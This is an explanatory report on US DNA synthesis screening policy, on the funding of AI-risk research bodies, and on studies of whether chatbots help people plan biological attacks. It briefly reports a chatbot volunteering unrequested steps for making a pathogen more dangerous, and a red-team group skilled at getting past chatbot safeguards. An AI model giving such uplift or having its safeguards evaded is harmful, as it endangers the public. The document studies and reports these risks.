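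On 29 April 2024, the White House science office published the framework that Biden's order had called for. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from companies that followed the framework. This made the previously voluntary guidance a condition of funding.

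The framework's main weakness was that suppliers vouched for their own compliance. A supplier could qualify by stating on its website, or to the customer and the funding agency, that it followed the framework. Makers of benchtop machines could do the same, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024). A careless company could issue much the same statement as a careful one, so researchers had no easy way to tell them apart.

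The requirement was due to begin in late April 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order behind it, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* explained to companies what the revocation meant for them. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

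Trump's instruction still called for screening. Rutgers University, advising its own researchers, quoted him as wanting a "commonsense approach" and screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". Verifiability had been the framework's main weakness, so specialists had reason to hope for something stronger, and they moved quickly to influence it.

In June 2025, Mackelprang compiled recommendations for the science office on behalf of EBRC, the engineering biology consortium (*Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, 2025). She proposed that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that had passed an outside assessment of their ability to screen sequences. She wanted this requirement to start by 1 January 2026, which would have been quick but possible if the government met its own deadline.

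The May order's 90-day deadline passed in early August 2025 with no new framework. According to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, the order had created uncertainty instead of strengthening oversight. Universities could not be sure which rules their scientists would have to follow, and suppliers considering buying better software did not know what standard it would have to meet.

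The administration continued to endorse screening. Its AI Action Plan called screening an important safeguard as AI changed the risks, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that favours covering the whole market. It was harder to decide who would test the suppliers and what would happen to those that failed.

Confusion lasted into the following autumn. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) warned companies on 2 October that a stricter federal standard was due to apply on 13 October. They would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences did not resemble anything on a government list. That was the right aim given the Microsoft study, but the government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised on how to meet the standard.

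### The Senate bill and the June letter

While the White House delayed, Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers. It would cover every company selling to American customers, regardless of who funded the research, and would require suppliers to undergo audits and adversarial tests.

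The bill also responds to the old complaint that regulation can't keep pace with technology. It would create a "sandbox" at NIST, the federal standards agency, where people could test biosecurity tools before the government relied on them. Officials would also have to review the government's existing biosecurity powers, propose how to fill the gaps, and begin carrying out the plan as far as current law allowed. The bill takes up only part of the biotechnology commission's plan, which recommended a single body with much wider duties, including licensing laboratories.

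Representatives August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill in the House. California legislators considered a bill with similar requirements for companies in the state. Gammack credited California for acting but argued that different rules in each state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

On 3 June 2026, supporters of DNA synthesis screening published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. GEN's *Open Letter* describes the signatories as life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and the Nobel laureate David Baker, who designs proteins.

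The signatories wrote that rapid progress in AI created "a real possibility" of eroding the knowledge barriers that had kept people from obtaining biological weapons. They called screening one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available, and wanted Congress to act in its current session. They described their letter as "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds".

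The signatories did agree on screening, but agreement on AI itself would have been harder to reach. Heads of AI companies were asking Congress to regulate another industry, and the bill would not make them test a model or delay a release. Inglesby had treated screening and compulsory tests of AI models as parts of the same programme. The letter helped the request for screening without committing its best-known signatories to the tests.

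DNA companies had more to lose from new rules, yet major American suppliers also supported a law for the whole market. Gammack admitted that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A law would impose the same burden on rivals that currently avoid it. This commercial interest is a reason to check the details of any rule the companies help write, but it does not make their account of the problem wrong. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support and shared concern about national security among the reasons for the policy's momentum. She also warns of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own rules.

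### The national policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening 15 months after Trump's deadline. The policy requires organisations and people who receive federal life-science funding, directly or through another grant holder, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified "Adherent Suppliers" (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

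To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a program that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report orders that raise concerns, and keep records for at least eight years. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

NIST has the largest job. It will write the standards for screening and for verifying suppliers' software, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. It will also red-team the software and the suppliers to test how well they perform. This goes further than the outside assessment Mackelprang requested, though it will begin almost two years later than she wanted.

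The table compares the policy with the framework it replaced and with the Senate bill.

| Measure | Purchases covered | How suppliers show that they screen | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework | Those by recipients of federal life-science funding | Their own statement | Replaced |
| 2026 national policy | Those by recipients of federal life-science funding | Software verified by NIST, and red-teaming | Full effect due in October 2027 |
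| Cotton–Klobuchar bill | Those by all US customers | Audits and adversarial tests | Not yet law |

The penalties fall on researchers and their employers. Compliance affects payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control how their laboratories buy DNA.

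The 2024 framework already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders, but now the verified screening services will also send flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. This could help investigators notice a customer whose orders look harmless to any one company, though it could also send them many innocent orders. The results will depend largely on how NIST designs the procedure.

*Science* described the response as "tempered praise from biosecurity experts". According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper article based on the *Science* report, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he pointed out that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time and might not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, and the rest of the policy depends on NIST carrying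 them out.

Kevin Esvelt, whose MIT students had tested chatbots in 2023, was glad that the government had at least begun to act, and he expected the policy to make misuse harder. But he found some of its important wording vague and thought the length threshold left a gap. He also expected the policy to create a lot of extra work for the biosafety officers who would have to apply it at each institution.

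Gronvall, who had proposed the funding condition in 2019, was the most cautious about what it could achieve. She called screening necessary but only one measure among many, and noted that a dangerous pathogen can be made without ordering synthetic DNA. She wanted more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

### Cost, older machines and buyers outside the rules

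The easiest objection to answer is cost, which Hovde and colleagues expect to be modest, partly because free screening software such as IBBIS's is available. Staff time is harder to reduce because someone still has to review doubtful orders. The new policy protects companies that pay for screening from being undercut by careless rivals, but only on sales to federally funded customers.

That limit is the policy's largest weakness, because it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The White House wants agencies to apply the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no means of enforcing this. Amodei and Casagrande had warned about AI helping people with little training. Such people are unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so the policy applies directly to some of the buyers who worry specialists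 least.

It could still protect against the others indirectly. A supplier that wants to sell to universities must install verified software, and may find it simpler to screen every customer than to run two systems. Esvelt hoped companies would do this. But nothing obliges them to, and a supplier with only private customers gains little by joining. An attacker would have good reason to look for such a supplier.

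Benchtop machines are a separate problem because a laboratory that owns one doesn't need to order DNA. The new policy is stricter about them than the 2024 framework, which covered the sale of the machines. A new machine must not run any job unless a verified screening program has authorised it, and may work offline only within limits that NIST has checked. But Gronvall pointed out that the rule does not cover the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to offer exchanges or buy back the old machines.

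Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian thought the whole strategy could not succeed without securing the machines, but they knew of nobody working on this full-time. They were also starting a programme on contract laboratories and automated laboratories, which do biological work for paying customers. In 2023, NTI's London study had recommended that governments encourage such businesses to check their customers.

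American rules also have limited effect abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers in poorer countries have no duty to screen, often because their governments haven't yet considered the subject. Hopkins thinks access to the American market could persuade foreign companies to adopt American standards, but this would have hardly any effect on companies that don't sell to the United States. ChinaTalk suggested putting screening on the agenda for talks on AI between Washington and Beijing, since it wouldn't require either country to slow its AI development.

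By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if it meets both targets, some suppliers will still fail. Its strategy therefore relies partly on deterring attackers, who couldn't easily tell which companies might let an order through. Such screening would make an attack harder and riskier, but the word "chokepoint" overstates its effect.

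The policy might also not last, because officials must review it at least every four years and a later president could revise it, as Trump replaced Biden's framework. A law would be harder to undo and could cover private buyers. NTI wants legislators to combine the House and Senate bills into one that applies to all suppliers, requires the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year, and mandates a review every two years. It also wants NIST to test screening software against sequences designed by AI. The signatories of the June letter had asked Congress to act before its session ended, but by November NTI was aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

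## Who paid for the work, and did the money discredit it?

Open Philanthropy funded several of the organisations that warned governments about AI and biological weapons, including RAND and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also held a stake in Anthropic, which new AI rules would affect. From October 2023, reporters and then Republican politicians argued that this money was steering American policy. The critics produced little evidence that the money or the ties changed what the specialists found or advised.

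### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's first two gifts to RAND came in 2023 and totalled $16 million, equal to about 3% of RAND's revenue in the 2024 financial year. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records the April gift, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records the October gift, made the same month President Biden signed his AI order. Good Ventures is the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend the money as he saw fit.

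| Date | Amount | How Matheny used it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two projects, RAND's graduate school and a China research centre |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | The Technology and Security Policy Center, which Jeff Alstott founded |
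| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

The later figures come from the same two funders, in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. After the criticism began, Open Philanthropy gave RAND as much again as it had in 2023. There were probably other gifts too, because Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $39.3 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, about $10 million more than the table shows for those years.

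Open Philanthropy classed the October gift as work on AI risk and listed no biosecurity programme among its uses, although DailyAI described the 2023 money as funding for AI and biosecurity. Some of Open Philanthropy's money did reach biologists at RAND. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* (December 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the Meselson Center, a small RAND unit that studies disease surveillance, DNA synthesis screening and the use of AI in biology.

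Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded, depended much more heavily on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch it, according to a copy of the grant page in Granted AI's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The Washington Examiner put the total at $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and reported that almost all of CSET's money at the time came from Open Philanthropy.

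Biosecurity groups had received large grants before chatbots became a concern. The largest known sum went to the Johns Hopkins Center, which had received at least $40 million by May 2022. Its funder also helped pay for Jonas Sandbrink's doctorate and IBBIS's screening program.

#### The Horizon fellows

Open Philanthropy also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge of AI and biosecurity in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In the autumn of 2023, Open Philanthropy's money paid more than a dozen fellows working on AI policy in Washington, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter that summarised Politico's reporting.

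The fellows worked in influential offices. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, each had one. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing where Dario Amodei warned about biological weapons, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees that were helping to write AI rules.

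The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, reports that Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, called Horizon a separate organisation and denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. But he also said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

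### The funder's ties to AI companies

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. By 2025 his stake was reportedly worth about $500 million. He transferred it to his charity that year to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, the Washington Examiner reported. Until then, he could profit from an AI company while financing much of the research on AI risk.

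Other ties were personal. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the October 2023 gift to RAND, was a director of Anthropic for a time. He left the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*.

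In September 2023, Matheny became one of the first five trustees of a trust that Anthropic had set up to make its directors consider the public as well as investors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees can elect and remove some of the company's directors, and would choose a majority of the board within four years. Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in the company. Large enough majorities of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

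Matheny therefore didn't stand to make money if Anthropic did well. But he helped govern the company while his staff at RAND advised the White House on rules for it. Anthropic announced its trustees on 19 September 2023, the same day Alstott recommended AI rules to the Senate.

He left in December 2023 to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The reason was sensible, but it applied just as much in October, when Biden signed the order.

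Later trustees also moved between policy and the company. Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Tino Cuellar, a former judge who had helped lead California's working group on advanced AI, became a trustee in January 2026 and then left the post to work for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Tino Cuellar*. The rule against financial interests evidently did not prevent him from taking the job.

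### From Politico to the Cruz letter

Politico reported on the fellows in October 2023 and, that December, on RAND's part in the executive order. According to Liberty Nation, a conservative outlet, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone from technical assistance to an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities.

The December story embarrassed a VentureBeat reporter, who had just written about a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft without mentioning its funding. She then found that all five authors, including Matheny and Alstott, had strong connections to effective altruism. Sella Nevo, one of the five and head of the Meselson Center, objected to Politico's "conspiratorial tone". He said that RAND had advised policymakers for decades, and that neither he nor his centre had known about the order.

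Some people at RAND were uneasy about the movement's ideas. Marek Posard, a RAND military sociologist, called the argument between effective altruists and those who want faster AI development a distraction. In VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* (January 2024), he said that neither philosophy was "particularly helpful" and that both rested on a small group's assumptions about the world. He also said that RAND valued diversity of thought and was a hard place to push an ideological agenda. He was evidently free to criticize these ideas publicly, though his comments don't show how many of his colleagues agreed.

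#### What Cruz got right and wrong

On 13 September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny asking for a detailed account of RAND's part in the order. He also asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had advised on it, and of anyone another organisation had paid to work there. He gave RAND two weeks to reply.

Cruz was right about the $16 million, but he was out of date when he told Matheny "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's trust. Matheny had left about nine months earlier. Cruz's other example of a personal tie was Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND who, he wrote, had left OpenAI's board in November 2023. Both ties had ended by the time he wrote, but both existed on the day Biden signed the order, so the mistake about Matheny does not refute his complaint.

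He was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune came from Facebook, and it had given OpenAI a grant. A charity can have a conflict of interest because its funder invests in a company, but that doesn't make it part of the company.

Cruz was concerned mainly with speech rather than biology. He presented the order as a way to control what Americans could see and share, and linked it to contracts under which RAND had studied misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. But the order's reporting rules did not specify which opinions a model could express.

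#### The documents of April 2026

The Washington Examiner's documents were about Benjamin Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought from CSET to the White House. They confirm how the government hired him but are weak evidence that a donor directed his work, since the public ultimately paid for his time.

The Washington Examiner pointed out that Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them, though a company can support a policy it did nothing to create. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that ties to CSET did not prove that its funders dictated anyone's views. Buchanan said that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The case concerned computer chips, so it adds little to the argument about biosecurity.

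### Which criticisms hold up?

#### Conflict of interest

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, thought Open Philanthropy favoured licensing AI developers because only a few rich companies could comply with the rules. "It concentrates existing monopolies," she said, according to The New American's account, which drew on Politico. Moskovitz's investment gave her good reason to suspect this, and Matheny's place on the trust made RAND's position worse.

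The policies fit her explanation less well. Biden's order created no licensing requirement, and its main reporting duty applied only to developers of the largest models, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Alstott had asked for outside tests that could delay a model's release, which would have burdened Anthropic too. DNA synthesis screening costs AI companies almost nothing, but calls for it began long before Anthropic existed.

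There was a conflict of interest, and RAND would have been wiser to keep Matheny off the trust while his staff worked on the order. No published document shows that the conflict changed their advice.

Much of the evidence against these organisations came from their own websites. Cruz's footnotes cite Open Philanthropy's grant pages, Horizon's list of fellows and Anthropic's announcement of the trust, so it would be unfair to call the arrangement secret. But a senator listening to a RAND witness was unlikely to have read those pages. Naming the funders at the hearing would have been better disclosure.

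#### Crowding out other harms from AI

Critics also feared that talk of catastrophe would distract politicians from racial bias, copyright and other problems people already faced. Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk firm Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk "pales into insignificance".

Warnings about biology may well have displaced concerns such as bias in some offices, since a senator's staff can follow only so many subjects. There is less sign of this in the executive order, which also dealt with civil rights. Congress did not pass the compulsory safety tests that Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins had requested, and a bill on bias might have failed for the same reasons. Supporting the criticism would require evidence that legislators dropped such a bill because of the warnings about biology, and neither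 Lazzaro nor DailyAI gave an example.

#### A small circle of experts

There is much stronger evidence that too few people were advising too many institutions. In autumn 2023, Paul Christiano was an Anthropic trustee and an adviser to the British government's AI taskforce, and Alstott was helping both the taskforce and the White House.

Nevo explained, reasonably, that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met some of them. A funder who wanted to support AI safety work in 2020 had few people to choose from.

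That explains how the circle formed, but officials still had to decide how much weight to give its members' agreement. They could overestimate how widely experts agreed even if everyone acted in good faith.

#### Skewed evidence

Some members of Congress criticised RAND in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was considering working with RAND on AI safety. They complained that organisations make claims about AI without evidence, produce research that others cannot reproduce and "hide behind secrecy". Their example was RAND's 2023 report on AI and biological attacks, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body*. DailyAI went further and suggested that Open Philanthropy's grants explained RAND's "unsubtle AI fearmongering".

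The complaint about method had some merit, since RAND had published a worrying interim conclusion before it finished its experiment. But the final results undercut the accusation that the funder wanted frightening findings. In January 2024 RAND reported that the language models it tested had given no significant help to people planning a biological attack. Sandbrink had also been cautious about the evidence.

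Money can also affect which questions researchers ask. A foundation that thinks AI might cause a catastrophe will pay for more studies of catastrophe than of faulty medical software, so officials will have more to read about catastrophe. That is probably the largest effect of Open Philanthropy's grants, and it would exist even if every funded study were honest. Secrecy in Gryphon Scientific's tests was a more serious problem, but Anthropic, not Open Philanthropy, had commissioned those tests.

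### Did officials stop listening?

The letter to NIST is the clearest early sign that the money lost RAND some trust. In early 2024, NIST employees also objected to the plan to give Christiano a senior post at its new AI Safety Institute. They feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity, according to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for the institute's work, which covered chemical and biological weapons. Christiano got the job that April and left Anthropic's trust to take it.

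Some biosecurity specialists were unhappy too. One in Washington, speaking anonymously, called the arrival of funders linked to effective altruism "an epic infiltration", according to a Politico report cited by VentureBeat. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, disputed the idea that these groups had fooled officials. He said the Defense Department had been working on AI long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". Beall ran a company that sold AI testing to governments, but he said it had taken no philanthropic money.

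Trump's revocation of the AI order in January 2025 hurt the policy that RAND had helped to write, but he had broader objections to regulating AI, so it is hard to tell whether distrust of RAND played any part. His administration went on using RAND's analysis, including its work on biosecurity. Young's office had taken a fellow, but the biotechnology commission he chaired did not ask for compulsory tests of AI models, so having a fellow did not commit him to everything the fellowship's funders wanted.

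The Johns Hopkins Center seems to have suffered least. According to Open Philanthropy's published figures, the center had received more from the funder by 2022 than RAND did in the following three years, yet Cruz and the Washington Examiner concentrated on RAND and CSET. A Republican-led House subcommittee still heard from Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins in December 2025, and the White House tightened its screening policy the following year. Officials may have privately become warier of particular advisers, but they continued to act on the part of the warning about DNA.

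## How serious did biosecurity experts think the threat was, and what did the tests show?

Three controlled studies published between January 2024 and February 2026 tested whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack, answer questions about making a weapon, or do the laboratory work needed to produce a virus. None found a statistically significant benefit on its main measure. But AI companies have since replaced the models tested, and specialists still disagree about the size of the danger. They disagree partly about facts that more experiments could settle and partly about how much evidence governments need before they act.

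### RAND's planning exercise

Unlike the MIT classroom exercise of 2023, an experiment that RAND ran with Gryphon Scientific later that year had a control group. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, and each team wrote a plan for one of four scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. They had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. In each scenario, one team used only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. RAND did not name the two chatbots it used, which were available in the summer of 2023.

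Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined each plan's biology score *b* and operations score *o* as √(*b* × *o*). A plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3 overall instead of the ordinary average of 5, because good logistics can't make up for biology that doesn't work.

Casagrande gave senators early results in December 2023. He wrote that teams with a chatbot had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one, but that the scientific side was not significantly different. He called this preliminary because so few teams had taken part. A month later, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported the final scores, which showed no significant difference between the two groups.

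| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | Internet and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.38 |
| Operations | 3.06 | 3.38 |
| Overall | 3.52 | 3.30 |

The final figures partly explain what Casagrande had seen. Teams with a chatbot scored higher on operations, and with one of the two chatbots the gap was 0.88 points. But even if that chatbot had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven, which is too often for researchers to normally call the result statistically significant.

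The judges did not rate any plan satisfactory. Who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added three teams to one scenario, and one, whose members were skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, scored highest of all 15. Mouton and colleagues attributed its strength in biology mainly to diligent reading of published research. Only four judges scored that plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered other teams' scores. The other two added teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology, and they came last and third from last although both had a chatbot.

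The exercise was too small to detect an effect of less than about one point in the overall score. RAND would have needed ten times as many teams to confirm a difference as small as the one it observed. One chatbot also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. RAND was therefore testing the developers' safeguards as well as the models' knowledge.

RAND said in its announcement that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might be an overstatement because the teams had only written plans. The report itself was worded more carefully and said that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

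### OpenAI's test of written answers

OpenAI published a larger experiment on 31 January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. The biologists who used GPT-4 had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. Each person worked alone, in a supervised session of up to five hours, on five written tasks that covered the stages of creating a biological threat. Gryphon wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, and its graders did not know who had used the model.

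GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Answers also became somewhat more complete. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the result as "at most a mild uplift". GPT-4 did not save people time or make the tasks seem easier. On two of the five tasks, though, students with the model did about as well as biologists without it.

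The experts and beginners used different versions of GPT-4, so the study does not establish that AI helps experts more. The safeguards on the ordinary version may explain part of the gap. The study was also too small to detect anything but very large effects. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product, but it did not claim to have proved GPT-4 safe. It said that future systems might give attackers sizeable help and that nobody had yet established how much help would be worrying.

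### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Both studies measured what people could write down, so neither addressed the old objection about tacit knowledge. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested that objection directly. In the summer of 2025, it gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions.

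*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly gave 77 people access to AI models and the internet, and 76 people access to the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

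The participants could use the leading models of the time from three companies, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous answers. They started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4. In the last weeks, they could also use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also progressed further through almost every stage of the work. The paper describes this as a positive trend.

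After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with AI would succeed at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as often as one without it. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely. Their estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, with a similarly wide range, so it would be wrong to multiply 1.4 by itself for each step of a longer project.

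The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because so few people finished. The designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while specialists and proven forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result still surprised most of the specialists and forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The trial also established how often novices succeed without AI, which specialists had disagreed about. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped pay for the trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither controlled the design.

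### Why the chatbots helped so little

The result could mean that novices lacked the manual skill to carry out good advice, or that the advice was bad. Researchers at SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, and at RAND analyzed the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the models often gave incorrect advice and conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

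Hong and colleagues found that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often chose the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with access to AI asked for materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A beginner had little chance of noticing the mistakes, though a trained biologist might have.

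This makes the trial less reassuring about later systems. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, and companies can improve a model's accuracy much more easily than a novice's manual skill. But their analysis measured only the quality of the advice, so it did not show that a new group of novices would succeed with it. Some of the difficulty in 2025 also came from the users, since 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

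### What companies say about newer models

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Anthropic said at the time that "our aim is not alarmism". None of the three claimed to have shown that a novice could develop such a weapon, and Anthropic's small trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been inconclusive.

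Specialists who test models for AI companies gave a more alarming account in April 2026. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, quotes David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist. A chatbot he tested described how to make a known pathogen more dangerous and, unprompted, gave further steps in an attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said, with a "deviousness and cunning" that he found chilling. The company added safeguards, which he considered insufficient.

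Kevin Esvelt of MIT told the Times that some chatbots had combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they accepted that risks remained.

Relman and Esvelt can judge an answer's accuracy far better than most people, so their alarm deserves weight. But in the cases they described, as in the MIT exercise, no one tried the same task without a chatbot for comparison. An expert also knows how to steer the conversation and which parts of an answer to ignore. The companies' reply is incomplete too, because public information can be hard to find, understand and put in order, and a chatbot may help someone do that even if it reveals nothing new.

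### Tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had long doubted that AI could replace what weapons specialists learn through hands-on work. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, says people can't learn from a textbook alone how to work out why an experiment failed and fix it next time.

Seven scientists at SecureBio, with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, disagreed in October 2026. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. They think their colleagues rely too heavily on inexperience to keep people safe.

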